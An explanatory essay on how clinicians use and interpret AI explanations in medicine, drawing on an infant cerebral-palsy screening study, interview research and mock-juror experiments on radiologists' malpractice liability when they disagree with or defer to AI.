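*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* looked at what clinicians did as well as what they said. For 18 months, the researchers followed the development of software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They spent 73 hours observing three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital, who used the software with nine infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, a condition meant to limit the untested software's effect on the infants' care.

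When the developers first asked what explanations they needed, the clinicians could not say. This became clearer with the second infant, when the software estimated the risk at 1% but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers then added a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second section, so that clinicians could replay the highest-risk sections and judge the movements for themselves.

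The eighth infant was the most informative case. The software put the infant's risk at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. The same clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She rewatched the video and carried out a standard movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

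The graph prompted a second look, which is what supporters of contrastive and evaluative designs hope for. The study doesn't report whether the infant had cerebral palsy, so the second look may have corrected a mistake or caused needless worry. Clinicians usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is one to two years old, and about nine in ten infants in the screening programme don't have it. Nine infants are far too few to measure accuracy.

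The paper also warns of an "illusion of understanding". The graph shows when the model's estimate rose but not why. While replaying a high-risk section of another infant's video, the clinicians noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy, and took it as what the model had detected. The model might have responded to something else entirely. A clinician who believes that the software reasons as she does may give its output too much weight. (The hospital, the university and one of the paper's authors may profit from the software, and two authors were also among the people studied.)

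### Why preferences are weak evidence

Clinicians can't easily judge which display makes them more accurate. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis usually doesn't find out at the time, so a persuasive error can seem like good advice. Kayser and colleagues' participants liked written explanations best, although when the AI was wrong, this format misled them the most. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists found three formats about equally helpful but did best with one of them.

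Clinicians can also object to AI support that helps them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies with 35 providers from six health systems. The providers made correct decisions more often when the AI summarised information and recommended treatment than when they had no AI, but they were sharply divided over the recommendations. A hospital that relied on a staff survey might have rejected the recommendations without learning whether they improved decisions.

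Preferences are better evidence of whether clinicians will use a tool at all. Interviews can also reveal concerns that an experiment would miss. Being sued was one of the biggest concerns for the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed.

### What worries physicians about the record

US physicians have to click through pop-up warnings about dangerous drugs, and the software records each click as evidence that they considered the risk. The physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed did not know whether opening an AI's explanation would also count as evidence that they had considered it. One wanted to correct the tool's mistakes but worried about how a tick in a feedback box would look in a lawsuit. Another would have reported errors by emailing the medical director instead of using the tool's feedback feature.

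They were also wary of following the AI. One physician had testified in a case where a doctor followed another provider's advice, which went against the guidelines, and was liable when a patient came to harm. The physician who testified expected courts to treat advice from software the same way. They therefore wanted guidelines on the screen partly for legal protection, which a display could provide without making decisions more accurate.

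### What mock jurors punish

Experiments with mock jurors point to a different legal risk, which is disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report from November, describes two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

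The figures appear to come from a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* with more than 1,300 participants. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), lead author Michael Bernstein says that missing something an AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Jurors tended to judge radiologists more harshly when the AI had disagreed with them, but giving jurors the AI's error rates reduced this tendency, according to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. A plausible reason is that a lawsuit concerns the one flag that was right, so jurors do not otherwise see the false alarms. In the German screening programme studied by Eisemann and colleagues, about ten of every eleven safety-net alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. A juror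 who knew that would find it easier to understand why a careful radiologist might dismiss an alert.

In a March 2026 *Nature Health* study, Bernstein and others then tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result affects how much a radiologist is blamed. The 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had breached her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after.

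The gap of about 22 percentage points is large, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33 points if the two groups were the same size. The missed diagnosis was the same in both versions, so the jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for her procedure. But she also looked at the scan twice in one version and only once in the other. A radiologist who read it twice after seeing the flag might have earned just as much credit, so the result does not isolate the effect of judging first.

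AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. That explanation fits this case poorly, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding. Jurors may have thought that a radiologist who looked only once was careless. The article also reports the researchers' view that reading twice should, in theory, improve accuracy by reducing anchoring and automation bias. Most experiments on reading order have not found human-first reading to be more accurate, so a hospital that adopted it for legal protection might see no improvement in accuracy, or even a slight decline.

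### From a vignette to a courtroom

Mock jurors read a short account and give an opinion. In a real trial, expert witnesses for each side would argue about what a competent radiologist should have seen, and the judge would instruct the jury on the law. The lawyers might also dispute whether the AI's flag was clear or how often it was wrong. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, and Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents on how AI changes liability in fields such as radiology. AJMC (2026), a healthcare news site, adds that the *Nature Health* study cannot predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist if the AI also missed the abnormality.

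Individual opinions don't translate directly into verdicts either. If a court drew juries of twelve at random from people like the participants, and 75% of those people saw a breach, about 95% of juries would start with a majority who saw one. If 53% saw a breach, about 47% of juries would. Deliberation could therefore make the order of reading matter much more than the 22-point gap suggests, or good expert testimony could make it irrelevant.

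### Liability as a reason to defer

Doctors may respond to a legal risk they have only heard about, whether or not real juries would behave this way. Suppose a radiologist sees 100 flags that look harmless to her, and she is right about 98 of them. If she dismisses them all, she misses two cancers, and each patient's lawyer can show the jury the flag she dismissed. If she orders follow-up scans for everyone, 98 patients are scanned unnecessarily, but few will sue. Finding the two cancers might justify the scans, but she would have much the same legal incentive to order them if it did not. Bernstein calls this pattern "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order extra tests that add cost and anxiety.

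No explanation removes this incentive. A contrastive explanation might help the radiologist see that the AI had mistaken a scar for a tumour, but the flag would still be in the record if she was wrong. Judicial AI could add to the problem, because after any missed fracture a lawyer could show the jury the map supporting a fracture. The defence could reply that the software also produces such maps for healthy spines.

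A human-first protocol creates another kind of evidence, a record of the doctor's first answer. If the breathless man's doctor wrote "heart failure" and changed it to "pneumonia" on the software's advice, the record would show that she had been right before she deferred. Knowing this might make her more willing to keep her first answer, or it might lead her to write something vague, which would undermine the monitoring that Angioni and Di Bello propose.

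The pressure to defer to the AI probably varies with the kind of advice. It should be strongest when the AI flags an abnormality on a scan and a follow-up test is easy to order, and weaker when the AI recommends an unusual drug, because a physician who follows the guideline instead has a recognised defence. None of the interviews or mock-jury studies measured how the fear of a lawsuit changes clinicians' decisions. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no detectable difference to their accuracy, but they were diagnosing written cases and could not be sued.

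Changes to the law could increase clinicians' deference to AI as well as reduce it. According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If the law protected doctors who followed bad AI advice but not those who rejected good advice, accepting the AI's answer would become legally safer even when a doctor thought it was wrong.
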